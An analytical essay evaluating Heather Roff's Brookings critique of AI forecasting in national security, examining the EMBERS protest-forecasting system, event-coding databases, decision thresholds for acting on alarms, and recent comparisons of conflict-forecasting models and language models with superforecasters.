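# Heather Roff on predictive analytics and national security at Brookings

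## What did Heather Roff write at Brookings, and what prompted it?

In November 2020 the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published *Uncomfortable Ground Truths*, a paper on predictive analytics in national security by Heather Roff, a political scientist who works on the ethics of military technology. Predictive analytics uses data and statistical or machine-learning models to estimate what will happen. Companies use it to guess what a customer will watch or buy next, and the German Marshall Fund's *Addressing the Harmful Effects of Predictive Analytics Technologies* gives Netflix and Amazon as examples. Governments use it for harder questions, such as whether a city will see riots or a border dispute will turn into a war. Roff (2020) argued that AI systems that forecast human behaviour rest on weaker data and theory than their users tend to suppose, and that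 senior leaders may rely on the forecasts too heavily as a result.

Roff was a nonresident fellow in foreign policy at Brookings while working mainly at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, a research centre that does much of its work for the US military. According to a biography on Government Executive's site, she had previously worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. She held both the Johns Hopkins and Brookings posts by October 2019, when the Carnegie Council (2019) interviewed her, so she was working in defence research when she wrote the 2020 paper. Her Brookings author page, *Heather M. Roff*, now lists her as a former fellow. In June 2024, the host of Carnegie Council's *AI, Military Ethics, & Being Alchemists of Meaning, avec Heather M. Roff* (2024) introduced her as a senior research scientist at the Center for Naval Analyses, which does research for the US Navy. Her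 position in 2025 and 2026 is unconfirmed.

### What governments wanted from forecasts

Officials have long wanted warning of a crisis while there is still time to send money, diplomats or troops. By 2020 they had far more data than analysts could read, and AI seemed to offer a way to process it. Roff's first example is the State Department's Center for Analytics, which opened on January 16, 2020. FedScoop's *State Department calls new Center for Analytics a 'strategic milestone'* reports that the department meant the center to serve about 75,000 employees at 200 posts, and said it was already forecasting trends in 5G wireless security and tracking foreign adversaries' activities. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, quoted the department's ambition to lead the world in "applying data analytics to evaluate and refine foreign policy".

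Roff wrote that the department had begun to seek "its own oracle". This is a little unfair to the centre, since much of its announced work was ordinary data management, such as training staff, giving them better tools and moving resources to where they were needed. The centre is good evidence that officials wanted data, but weaker evidence that diplomats were about to act on machine forecasts of people's behaviour.

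Her Chinese example is more relevant. In 2018 China unveiled what its developers called a geopolitical environment simulation and prediction platform. Roff describes it as a giant predictive model of geopolitics joined to a recommender system, software that suggests courses of action much as a shop's website suggests products. One of her two sources is a 2019 opinion piece in Scientific American, *Algorithmic Foreign Policy*, in which Abishur Prakash wrote that the platform gives suggestions to Chinese diplomats and that, according to one source, a similar system had vetted almost every recent foreign investment project. Her other source is Chen's report for the South China Morning Post, *Artificial intelligence, immune to fear or favour, is helping to make China's foreign policy*, which described several prototypes in development and one early-stage machine, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences,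 already in use at the Foreign Ministry. These accounts show that governments were interested in forecasting systems, but they give little evidence of whether the forecasts were any good. Prakash gave no success rate for the Chinese platform or for the CIA, which he said could in some cases predict social unrest three to five days ahead.

Armed forces wanted help with decisions as well as warnings. Decision-support systems are software that gives people predictions, assessments or recommended actions but leaves the decision to them. Roff points to a 2019 US Navy programme to connect Aegis, the combat system on many of its warships, to an AI mission planner. The planner would generate possible courses of action and simulate each one faster than real time. The Naval Postgraduate School set out the reasoning that October in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Support of Decision Superiority*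 (2019): crews had less time to decide, more data to absorb and more systems to manage, and the Navy had so far focused on describing the battle rather than predicting the consequences of each option. The demand has continued, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, later asked for software that separates drafting such plans from judging them, so that they can be judged faster.

Forecasting unrest or war requires data on past events, and most of it comes from the news. Event coding turns news text into structured records of who did what, where and when. From a report that teachers marched on a ministry in La Paz on Tuesday, a coder would enter an actor, an action, a target, a place and a date. Roff's paper discusses two large collections of such records. DARPA built the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System (ICEWS), and Roff calls the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT)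 a more transparent version of it. She describes both as systems for forecasting international crises for US intelligence analysts. That description fits ICEWS better than GDELT, an open database that others use to build forecasts. Software does the coding in both, which is quick and cheap but introduces its own errors, such as when three newspapers cover one march and the software may record three.

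Such errors do damage in two places, because developers use event records both to train a model and to score it. To score it, they need a ground truth, an independent record of what happened, to check the model's output against. The usual scores are precision, the share of the model's alerts that prove right, and recall, the share of real events that it predicted.

If a system issues 50 protest alerts for a country in one month, each for a particular town and day, and 40 come true, its precision is 80%. If the country had 100 protests that month, the system predicted 40% of them, which is its recall. An official who hears only the precision will not know that the system missed 60 protests. Developers can usually raise one score by accepting a lower value for the other. Issuing an alert for each of 50 towns on each of 30 days would catch all 100 protests and raise recall to 100%, but it would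 take 1,500 alerts, and precision would fall below 7%. Both scores also depend on the accuracy of the protest record. If the coders overlooked 50 of the 60 protests that the system missed, its recall would appear to be 80%, and the error could not be detected from the score alone.

### The argument of the 2020 paper

Roff discusses only systems that predict social behaviour, particularly in national security. She excludes optimisation problems in planning and forecasts of physical processes, such as when an aircraft part will fail from use, corrosion or heat. The distinction makes sense because an engineer can run a hundred identical pumps until they break, but nobody can ethically or accurately run the controlled studies that would show what all people do in a given situation. In practice, the distinction is blurry. The Navy's planner is largely an optimiser, and it seems to fall under Roff's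 argument only to the extent that its simulations rely on assumptions about what an enemy commander will do.

Within that scope, Roff makes one claim about knowledge and another about leaders. Her claim about knowledge starts from the point that a developer needs some theory of why people protest to decide which data bear on whether they will. Psychology, sociology and political science offer competing theories, and each calls for different evidence. Roff writes that AI systems are "typically atheoretical", or else their builders reduce several theories to proxy variables, which are measurable stand-ins (angry posts, say, for willingness to march). Developers also choose the algorithm, its settings and the dataset, and they inherit the biases of whoever made that dataset. She thinks more data does not solve this, because past events had causes that the data never captured. The developer is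 left with correlations between what people talk about doing and other variables.

Most of her evidence comes from EMBERS, a US-funded research system that forecast civil unrest and other events from public data, and from ANEW, a list of English words rated for emotion by American students, which EMBERS used to score text. She treats the step from limited evidence to a general conclusion as a matter of inductive risk, in which the consequences of being wrong matter. She also discusses a cruder case from outside security, a study posted in 2016 by Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang that tried to infer from photographs of faces whether people were criminals. Roff objects that they confused classification with prediction. Software can sort photographs into two groups, but crime is a set of behaviours, which a face doesn't show.

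Roff uses "ground truth", the key phrase in her title, in two senses. One is the ordinary sense of a record of past events, which trained people can compile for as long as somebody pays them. The other is advance knowledge of what people will do in a specific situation, which she writes that we don't have. Nobody can check a forecast without a record of what happened, but forecasters always work without advance knowledge, and weather services still publish useful probabilities every day. Her complaint that reliable records are expensive and run out therefore seems more damaging to the systems she has in mind.

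Roff claims that leaders "may place too much reliance on these estimations without understanding their limitations". She gives little evidence for this, and describes no decision that went wrong because an official trusted a model. The one practitioner she quotes on the subject is Philip Schrodt, a political scientist known for work on event data, who told the Chronicle of Higher Education in 2014, "We do our models but then throw them over the wall". He added that modellers did not know what happened to the models afterwards, or of specific cases in which the models had changed policy. This supports Roff's point that modellers and policy staff barely talk to each other. It does not show that leaders trust the models too much, because it is equally consistent with leaders never reading them.

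Roff sees "great utility in pursuing these technologies" when systems come with an accurate account of their assumptions, data sources and design choices, and when their makers try to reduce bias and are open about the systems' limits. She acknowledges that human forecasters may be no better in some cases. She chose EMBERS because it was a strong project, reasoning that problems found there should make officials warier of smaller, less well-funded ones.

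Roff responds to the wall that Schrodt described with recommendations for the people on each side of it. Policy staff should look "under the hood" of prediction systems to learn how they work and when they fail, and get some idea of what a good one looks like. Developers should stop attending to "just their part" and communicate uncertainty honestly, a phrase she takes from the economist Charles Manski. In the example above, an official who receives a protest alert would also learn that four in five such alerts come true, that the system misses more than half of all protests, and how recently anyone checked those figures against a human record. This advice seems sensible and fairly easy to follow, but it is rather general. Roff sets no minimum accuracy for including a forecast in a briefing, and she does not name an office that should do the checking.

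### Self-driving cars and a shorter commentary

Roff had taken the same approach to self-driving cars two years earlier. Much of the debate about their ethics concerned the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In *The folly of trolleys*, Roff (2018) argued that one should first look at how a car makes decisions. She took the most likely model to be a partially observable Markov decision process. The car's sensors never capture the complete state of the road, so its software assigns a probability to each possible state. It picks the action with the best expected reward, giving less weight to later rewards, then observes the result, updates the probabilities and picks again. The bystander makes one choice with known outcomes, whereas the car makes thousands of choices whose outcomes are uncertain.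 Training also can't teach the car the right answer to a trolley case unless somebody has already decided what that answer is. Roff therefore turned to the objectives that engineers choose, such as how to trade energy use against comfort, or whom the cars will serve, given that deliveries may be profitable in affluent areas but not in poor districts without a supermarket.

The comparison also shows why forecasting unrest is harder. A learning machine improves by repetition. Roff cites a team at Carnegie Mellon University that let a drone crash more than 11,500 times while it learned to navigate, but a government cannot rerun a coup to train a forecasting system.

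The third piece is a short commentary for general readers, Brookings' *Forecasting and predictive analytics*. It is undated, but it refers readers to the November 2020 report, so it probably came out with the report or soon after. In it, Roff criticizes EMBERS much more harshly than she does in the paper. She wrote in the paper that EMBERS "sets a high standard" and that readers should not take her criticism as dismissing its approach, but in the commentary she wrote that its designers had built "a house of cards" by relying on the ANEW word list. These views are hard to reconcile, and the choice between them depends on how much of the forecasting the word list did.

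## Does Roff's case against the EMBERS forecasting system hold up?

Roff's case holds up only in part. Published descriptions of EMBERS's five protest models mention keyword counts, phrases, chains of tweets and past events, but not scores from ANEW, the word list central to her criticism. Her complaint about automated event coding is mostly accurate, but it applies mainly to other systems. She argues more convincingly that nobody could test EMBERS properly once people stopped compiling protest records by hand.

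### From tweets to alerts

EMBERS was part of a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and began issuing live forecasts in November 2012. Naren Ramakrishnan, the computer scientist who led EMBERS, said in Virginia Tech's *Researchers study new ways to forecast critical societal events* (2012) that automatic alerts would let analysts "focus on interpreting the discoveries". *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) reports that the system covered ten Latin American countries and took in about 15 gigabytes of data a day, including tweets, news, blogs and financial data.

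Software then identified each text's language, reduced words to root forms, picked out names, and worked out which place and date the text referred to. When one tweet announced that a union would meet "tomorrow", for example, the software replaced the word with January 15, 2013. EMBERS also computed emotion scores from ANEW at this stage.

Five models then worked separately on the results:

- The planned-protest model searched for announcements. It looked for a phrase such as "plan to strike" with a future date in the same sentence, and ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets. It also collected Facebook event pages that mentioned protests.
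- The volume-based model estimated the chance of unrest in a country by logistic regression, a standard statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. Its inputs included daily counts of protest-related words, exchange rates, use of the anonymity network Tor, and records from GDELT and ICEWS.
- The dynamic query expansion model started with a few words such as "protest" and "march", found tweets that contained them, added the most distinctive words from those tweets, and repeated the search until the list settled. In *EMBERS at 4 years*, Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016) report that it picked up Venezuelan protests over a shortage of toilet paper, which a fixed list of keywords would probably have missed.
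- The cascades model tracked how a topic spread when a user's followers tweeted about it soon afterwards, then their followers, and so on. Its inputs, according to Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues (2015) in *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades*, were measures such as the size, duration and growth of these chains.
- The baseline model used only past protests. If the same group had protested for the same reason, in the same place and on the same weekday, at least twice in three months, it predicted another such protest two weeks ahead.

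A final stage merged the models' alerts, deleted duplicates and filled in missing details with the most common values in the GSR, the hand-coded record of protests. If a model predicted an improbable combination of place, cause and group, the software could move the alert to a more likely city nearby. It also suppressed alerts with low predicted scores. By 2014 EMBERS was sending about 40 alerts a day.

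### How an alert earned its score

Each alert gave a date, a city, the group that would protest, the reason, whether to expect violence, and a probability. Analysts at MITRE, a research organisation that works for the US government, compiled the GSR from newspapers and checked the alerts against it every month. An alert that matched a real protest could earn up to four points:

Quality = date + location + event type + population

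A forecast scored a full point for the exact date and lost a seventh of a point for each day of error. For location, it scored a third of a point each for the right country, state and city. For event type, it scored a third for predicting unrest at all, a third for the right reason and a third for correctly predicting whether there would be violence. For population, it scored either a full point or zero.

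Suppose an alert predicts that teachers will march peacefully over pay in the Venezuelan city of Maracaibo on Tuesday. On Thursday, teachers march over pay in Cabimas, in the same state, and the march turns violent. The alert scores 5/7 for date, 2/3 for location, 2/3 for event type and 1 for population, or about 3.05. It got the day, the city and the violence wrong and still scored above three, so an average of 3.4 does not mean the typical alert was nearly perfect.

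The rules for precision and recall were looser still. An alert counted as correct if it could be paired with a protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date and came before the newspaper report. An optional stricter rule also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 km of each other. In *Combining Heterogeneous Data Sources for Civil Unrest Forecasting*, Korkmaz, Cadena and colleagues (2015) count 4,454 protests in Mexico over 22 months, or nearly seven a day. With so many protests, an alert for Mexico didn't have to be very exact to count as correct, although EMBERS could not have raised its precision by flooding Mexico with alerts, because each protest could match only one.

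### Four years of results

Muthiah and colleagues reported how EMBERS performed against IARPA's targets after one, two and three years. It is unclear whether these figures were calculated using the 300 km rule.

| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Mean lead time (days) | 3.89 | 7.54 | 9.76 | 7 |
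| Mean quality (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Mean probability score | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

By month 36, EMBERS had passed three targets and narrowly missed those for recall and quality. These are good results. Outsiders scored its live forecasts, which is a much harder test than fitting a model to old data.

Much of EMBERS's success came from finding announcements and projecting past patterns forward. The team found lead time the easiest target because organisers often publicise large protests weeks ahead. The planned-protest model produced about 68% of the alerts during Brazil's mass protests of June 2013. The baseline model, which used no current news, scored 3.0 for quality in a month when the whole system scored 3.11, according to Ramakrishnan and colleagues. It also gave a fixed two weeks' notice, which would have raised the average lead time.

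The team therefore needed to show that EMBERS did better than a simple projection. They compared it with a base-rate model, which issued alerts based on how often protests had occurred in the previous three months. EMBERS's quality score was about 0.4 points higher under the looser matching rule and 1.0 higher under the 300 km rule, so it seems to have added most when the location mattered. The base-rate model did about as well in quiet months such as November 2013, but EMBERS led by nearly half a point in months of major upheaval, when a government most needs a warning.

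EMBERS still missed some important events. It followed the growth of the June 2013 protests in Brazil but missed their start. It forecast a nationwide protest in Mexico on December 1, 2014, but not the cities or the scale, perhaps because protesters wrote the date as "#1Dmx", which the software did not recognise.

The most revealing failure came in March 2015, when around a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff and EMBERS missed the surge. The developers had recently changed the software that interpreted dates, and had translated its Portuguese rules from the Spanish ones. These rules worked poorly, so the planned-protest model overlooked announcements until the team fixed the rules. This is close to the mistake Roff warned about, since the developers had carried a language tool over to people whose language it did not fit. But the tool interpreted dates, and the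 failure did not involve the emotion scores.

### The word list

ANEW dates from 1999, when Margaret Bradley and Peter Lang asked introductory psychology students at the University of Florida to rate English words. Each student rated 100 to 150 words for pleasure, arousal and dominance on nine-point scales, and the average ratings became the words' scores. Roff objects that EMBERS applied the tastes of one group of young Americans to several continents. "Diploma" and "graduate" were among the highest-scoring words, as one might expect from students. The religious words, such as "church" and "savior", were all Christian, and she counted 12 words for women and five for men. The students also disagreed with each other, with women giving "lesbian" an average of 3.38 on the pleasure scale and men giving it 6.00.

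Later adaptations of the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW) give Roff some support. Researchers in Spain collected ratings from 560 women and 160 men at Spanish universities in 2007, and Roff reports that they found "remarkable" statistical differences from the American ratings. Soares, Comesaña and colleagues (2012) collected ratings from 958 students for *The adaptation of the Affective Norms for English Words (ANEW) for European Portuguese*. According to Roff, they also found significant differences and could not translate some words without changing the meaning. Both adaptations used ratings from Europeans, so they may not fit Latin America either, though local ratings are probably better than translated American ones. GDELT's developers chose local ratings for Spanish text, according to the GDELT Project's *Spanish Edition of ANEW Now Available in GCAM*. Roff does not give the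 size of the differences, and a statistically significant difference can be too small to affect a forecast.

These are good reasons not to treat an ANEW score as a measure of the mood in Caracas. Whether they damage EMBERS depends on which models used the scores. *The EMBERS Architecture for Streaming Predictive Analytics* (2014), by Doyle, Katz and colleagues, which Roff cites, confirms that EMBERS computed the scores from ANEW "and translations". It describes the date, location and sentiment results together as important inputs to the predictive models. But it names no model that used the sentiment scores, and it refers readers for details of the models to the 2014 paper by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in which none of the five models has ANEW among its inputs.

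The volume-based model is the most likely to have used an emotion score, because it combined so many kinds of data. Korkmaz and colleagues list its 2,988 inputs, of which 2,886 were daily counts of keywords in tweets, news and blogs. The closest to an emotion score were 20 measures of average tone from GDELT. The ANEW scores may have been useful in EMBERS's forecasts of elections and disease outbreaks, or in some undocumented version of the protest models, but nothing in these descriptions suggests that the protest forecasts depended on them.

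Muthiah and colleagues tested EMBERS with whole categories of data removed. They found that social media mainly helped it catch more protests, while news and blogs gave it earlier warning. They did not remove the emotion scores separately, so the experiment can't settle the question directly.

Even a model that used ANEW might have worked despite the list's faults. A regression uses past protests to estimate how much weight to give each input, and the method in the volume-based model sets the weight of most unhelpful inputs to zero. If the Florida ratings had no connection with unrest in Venezuela, the model would probably have dropped them. The risk would be greater in the Middle East and North Africa, where EMBERS later expanded. A list whose only religious terms are Christian fits those countries worse, and the month-36 results cover only Latin America.

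On this evidence, the "house of cards" charge fails. In the Brookings commentary where she makes it, Roff also says that the designers never took the time to ask whether ANEW suited their purpose, but she identifies no forecast that went wrong because of it. Her longer, milder paper is the better guide. In it, she accepts that EMBERS predicted a high percentage of unrest events in many cases, and that the rest of the system may make up for weak sentiment analysis.

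### Errors in event coding

Roff's second objection is that software codes events badly. She relies on *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* by Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), a study of the GDELT and ICEWS databases that Ramakrishnan co-wrote. Their records for Latin America matched poorly, with an average correlation of 0.317, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Only 21% of the protest events in GDELT referred to real protests, according to a summary by Northeastern University, while ICEWS did better but recorded some events more than once. Citing the study's supplementary material, Roff adds that GDELT categorized events correctly 16.2% of the time on average and 35.3% of the time for protests, which she calls "worse than flipping a coin".

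A coin is the wrong comparison because it has only two sides. Korkmaz and colleagues explain that both databases sort events into 20 categories, ranging from public statements to mass violence. A random guess among 20 would be right 5% of the time, so 35.3% would be about seven times better than chance. It is unclear whether the test used all 20 categories, and someone who knew which were most common could beat 5% by guessing those. But 35.3% is far too low for anyone who wants to count protests, and the 21% figure would have supported Roff's point better than the coin comparison.

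These errors probably did little harm to EMBERS. GDELT and ICEWS supplied data to only one of its five models, and Korkmaz and colleagues were surprised to find that neither gave a particularly strong signal of protests. Their model relied mostly on keywords. In five of six countries, it did better than a rule that assumed tomorrow would be like today. But they chose the threshold for predicting a protest using the same days on which they tested the model, which makes it look more accurate than it is. Roff acknowledges that Wang and colleagues did not assess EMBERS. MITRE's analysts scored it against their own record, so GDELT's mistakes could not affect its scores.

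The hand-coded record also had gaps. David Lazer, a co-author of the study, told Northeastern University that an event missing from newspapers and similar outlets will be missing from these databases too, however important it is. The same must be true of the GSR, which MITRE compiled from newspapers. EMBERS's recall of 0.79 therefore covers only protests that newspapers reported, and its success with unreported protests is unknown.

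### The loss of the gold standard

Roff's third objection is to AutoGSR, software that Ramakrishnan and a colleague, Parang Saraf, proposed in 2016 to continue the hand-coded GSR. MITRE had compiled the GSR only for the period of the original project. Roff reports that AutoGSR identified protests with high accuracy and recall over three months in 2015 but could still count one event several times. She concludes that it is another probabilistic system and cannot serve as a true ground truth.

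This affects any later claim about EMBERS's accuracy, but not the month-36 results, which rest on the hand-coded record. EMBERS and AutoGSR both interpret news text by machine, so they can make related mistakes. For example, if a union announces a strike and then calls it off, EMBERS might predict the strike and AutoGSR might mistake an article about the cancellation for a report that the strike took place. The false alert would then count as correct. Errors in the record would also affect the forecasts, because the baseline model learns from the record and the merging stage uses it to fill in missing details.

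Roff goes a little too far in treating an automated record as unfit for the purpose. People could check a few hundred AutoGSR entries each month, search a sample of newspapers for protests that it missed, and publish the error rates. That would cost much less than coding every protest by hand, but somebody would have to keep paying for these checks. Muthiah and colleagues describe the GSR as the most labour-intensive part of the project and say they were looking for ways to reduce the human work. Without regular checks, an official could learn little from a high score against AutoGSR.

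### What analysts received, and what EMBERS could not foresee

Analysts in several branches of government used EMBERS, and Muthiah and colleagues found that they wanted different things from it. Some asked for as many alerts as possible and filtered them with their usual methods. Others preferred fewer, more reliable alerts as data for a specific question, such as whether trouble in the oil markets led to unrest in Venezuela. Each alert had an expected quality score, which let analysts adjust how many they received. They could also open an audit trail of the articles and tweets behind an alert, and remove a source to see how the forecast changed. These features are close to the look "under the hood" that Roff recommends, though her paper doesn't mention them.

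The automatic written summaries were less impressive. One predicted a violent protest by business people in Caracas on February 18, 2014. It gave a measure of statistical significance to 14 decimal places, and its background section included an accusation by President Nicolás Maduro dated December 2014, ten months after the forecast. An analyst would probably notice the wrong date, but might well mistake the decimals for real precision. The team does not report any policy decision that changed because of an alert.

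Muthiah and colleagues acknowledged EMBERS's limits. It did best with planned protests, because organisers publish the time and place, and it could learn recurring ones, such as the weekly gatherings of mothers whose children disappeared under Argentina's military dictatorship. Spontaneous protests were harder to forecast, because anger may build for years and a forecaster has to work out which incident will trigger one. The team thought it might be impossible to foresee the start of rare upheavals such as the rise of Islamic State, although models should be able to track them once they had begun.

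They also recognised that governments could abuse the forecasts, but they wanted to make governments transparent and accountable rather than outlaw the research. They argued that early warning could help a government settle a grievance before people marched, and that better information about what citizens want might even encourage some dictatorships to accept a transition to democracy. This seems optimistic, because an alert that names the city, the day and the group is at least as useful to police who want to stop a march as to a minister who wants to settle the dispute. Roff's paper is about the harm that wrong forecasts can do, but this danger grows as the forecasts improve.

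## Can forecasts of human behaviour be good enough for security decisions?

Forecasts can be good enough to justify cheap precautions, such as sending extra diplomats. By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting world events about as well as expert humans. Forecasts are much less useful for choosing an intervention, because that choice depends on what the intervention would cause, and no later record can show what would have happened without it. Roff's general argument is strong on interventions but too pessimistic about warnings.

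### Roff's argument, step by step

Roff starts with a familiar problem in the philosophy of science. If protests followed the last ten rises in the price of bread, that doesn't prove they will follow the next one. She quotes *Exploring Inductive Risk*, a book edited by Kevin Elliott and Ted Richards, which says that observations "never guarantee the truth of generalized conclusions". The risk of drawing a wrong conclusion this way, called inductive risk, matters more when the error would do more harm. Though Roff leaves this mostly implicit, the evidence a forecast needs therefore depends on what officials will do with it, so a weak forecast may justify a phone call to an embassy but not an airstrike.

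A good theory makes the step from evidence to conclusion less risky. If bread prices lead to protests because people blame the government for them, an analyst can ask whether people will still blame the new one after a change of government. A model that has only found the correlation gives no reason to expect it to last. Citing the philosopher Heather Douglas, Roff adds that systems with many kinds of data have a weight-of-evidence problem. When tweets point to a riot and an ambassador's report points to calm, somebody has to decide how much each should count.

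Developers make many such choices, so their values get into the model. The clearest example is probably how likely an event must be before the software raises an alarm, since that depends on whether they think a missed war is worse than a wasted deployment. Finally, Roff thinks it may be impossible to isolate causes in foreign affairs, because many factors operate at once and different ones matter in different situations.

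Software said to detect criminality from faces shows how badly prediction can go wrong without a theory. Roff reports that Wu and Zhang took down their paper after an international outcry, but defended it as extending face recognition from traits such as age to a "sociopsychological dimension". Researchers at Harrisburg University later made a similar claim in a study that was rejected for publication. Without a credible explanation of why people with certain faces would break the law, a pattern in one set of photographs gives no reason to expect it in another. For example, if the convicts' pictures came from police files and the others from elsewhere, software could score well just by telling the two kinds of photograph apart.

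This is an extreme case, and the criticism that prediction systems lack theory applies to some much more than others. EMBERS got many of its protest forecasts from announcements, using the simple theory that people who announce a march usually mean to hold one.

Roff made a more specific objection in her 2019 interview with the Carnegie Council. She doubted that planners would have enough data on how an adversary will behave for software to recommend a military course of action. Wars are rare, they change quickly and politics drives them, so planners may have little data about the conflict they face even if they have plenty about others. She was much more comfortable with the Pentagon using AI for logistics, maintenance and its backlog of security clearances.

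### What an alarm is worth

When an event is rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate model can be false. The following numbers are an illustration, not Roff's. Suppose that 1% of country-months (one country over one month) have a crisis, and that a model flags 90% of crisis months and 5% of calm ones. In 10,000 country-months, the model flags 90 of the 100 crisis months. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 calm months, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are right.

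That may sound useless, but the alarm has raised the probability of a crisis from 1% to 15%, and when the model stays silent the probability falls to about 0.1%. Whether 15% is enough depends on the costs. Let p be the probability of a crisis, F the cost of acting on a false alarm, and M the loss from failing to act before a real crisis. Acting is worthwhile when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

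p > F / (F + M)

If sending envoys costs $5 million on a false alarm, and failing to send them before a real crisis loses $95 million, the threshold for acting is 5% and the alarm justifies the trip. If an evacuation costs $50 million on a false alarm, and failing to evacuate before a real crisis loses $150 million, the threshold is 25% and officials should wait for more evidence. An alarm from this model justifies acting only when the loss from missing a real crisis is more than 5.5 times the cost of a false alarm.

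Officials need numbers to make this comparison. *Getting it Righter, Faster* (2017), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of a UN warning that famine was "likely" in Nigeria, Somalia and Yemen. That word doesn't help anyone divide aid among the three countries, but a separate probability for each would.

M is much harder to estimate than p because it depends on how much good the envoys would do. If they achieved only a tenth as much, M would fall to $9.5 million, the threshold would rise from 5% to about 34%, and the same 15% alarm would no longer justify the trip.

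### Which claims have a ground truth?

Anyone with a reliable record of protests can check a forecast that a city will see one by Friday. Roff warns that prediction systems "may never access a ground truth", but for forecasts like this one the main obstacle, as with EMBERS, is the cost of keeping the record. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, for instance, publishes counts of deaths in armed conflict that forecasters use to score their models. The counts have gaps, but they are good enough to show that some models are better than others.

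Roff's denial is much more convincing for claims about what an intervention would cause. If a government sends envoys and no war follows, nobody can observe what would have happened without them. This also makes ordinary warnings harder to score, because a warning that leads officials to prevent a war will look like a false alarm.

Conditional forecasts don't quite solve the problem, because they don't isolate the effect of a decision. Suppose a forecaster says that war is more likely if the United States sends troops to a border. This could be true even if the troops deter an attack, because governments tend to send troops where war is already likely. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, suggests that AI could make forecasts for many combinations of circumstances and compare those that differ only in the decision. At least one company tries something similar, but no study has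 measured how well it works.

Alexander also reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. In November 2026, experts there still thought AI trailed the best human forecasters on such questions. They are now running tests in Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This is a sensible way to find out whether AI can tell causes from correlations at all, though a game is easier to forecast than a real war.

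Human analysts also generalise from a handful of wars, bring their own values to the evidence and can't rerun history. Roff concedes that people may forecast no better than machines. This weakens her case more than she allows, because an official who rejects a model's forecast still has to rely on somebody's judgement. An imperfect model may be worth using if it forecasts better than the analysts available. According to CNAS, the winners of a US intelligence forecasting tournament held from 2011 to 2015 combined the forecasts of many people and did better than the intelligence community's own analysts.

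### Conflict forecasts since 2020

Armed conflict is hard to forecast because most places are peaceful most of the time. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) report in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* that 87% of the country-months in their data had no conflict deaths. They run VIEWS, an early-warning system for political violence, and have organised two forecasting competitions.

*Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (2022) describes the earlier competition, in which 15 teams forecast changes in the level of violence. Most of the models did worse, on common measures, than a simple rule that always predicted no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of conflict in previously peaceful places, where a warning would be most valuable.

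For the later competition, 13 teams forecast deaths in each month from July 2024 to June 2025, using data that ended in April 2024. The organisers wanted a range of outcomes with probabilities instead of a single number. A 1% chance of 120 deaths averages 1.2, much the same as one near-certain death, but an aid agency would prepare very differently for the two. PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute that launched the challenge, reported that in February 2025 the organisers' benchmark model was ahead of every team in both the national and local rankings. The ranking was interim, but it suggests the more elaborate models had done little to improve the forecasts by then.

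VIEWS has done better at forecasting which conflicts will be deadliest. According to ReliefWeb, it identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. Such forecasts are useful for dividing an aid budget, but they are easier than predicting a new war because many of the deadliest conflicts last for years.

These results partly support Roff on rare events, but another model is evidence against her view on theory. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a neural network that uses only the place and time of past violence. On the main accuracy measure, it did better than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used economic and political data, for all three types of violence tested. A model with almost no political theory can therefore forecast well, at least while conflicts continue to follow old patterns. But a diplomat can't use it to learn why a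 conflict is spreading or what might stop it.

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, did poorly in one recent test of conflict forecasting. Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two of them whether deaths in 22 countries would rise more than 30% above their recent level over the next 30 days. On 660 test cases, a simple regression scored 0.402 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Llama 3.3 scored 0.374. GPT-4o scored 0.333, the same as a rule that always predicted escalation. Llama predicted escalation every time in the seven countries with the least news coverage for their level of violence. GPT-4o never predicted it in the four countries with the most coverage for their level of violence, so it missed all five escalations that occurred there.

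Nemkova concludes that the language models were categorising countries instead of forecasting. The comparison was uneven, because the regression used recent deaths while the language models received only a country's name and a date. But both language models did worse overall when Nemkova added three months of event counts, so missing data can't fully explain their performance. Both are old by the standards of late 2026, and neither had the search tools that the best forecasting systems now use. Most of the regression's alarms were false, between 67% and 77% depending on the group of countries.

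### Language models against expert forecasters

Newer systems do much better. Testing them on past events can be misleading, because a model's training data may include the outcomes. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that instructing a model to answer as if the outcome were unknown does not reliably solve this. The best tests therefore use questions about events that have not happened yet.

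One such test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions come from statistical series, including a database of political violence. Others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and are often about one-off events. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the best of these, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time (p = 0.41). Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

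The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair and the institute acknowledges the problem.

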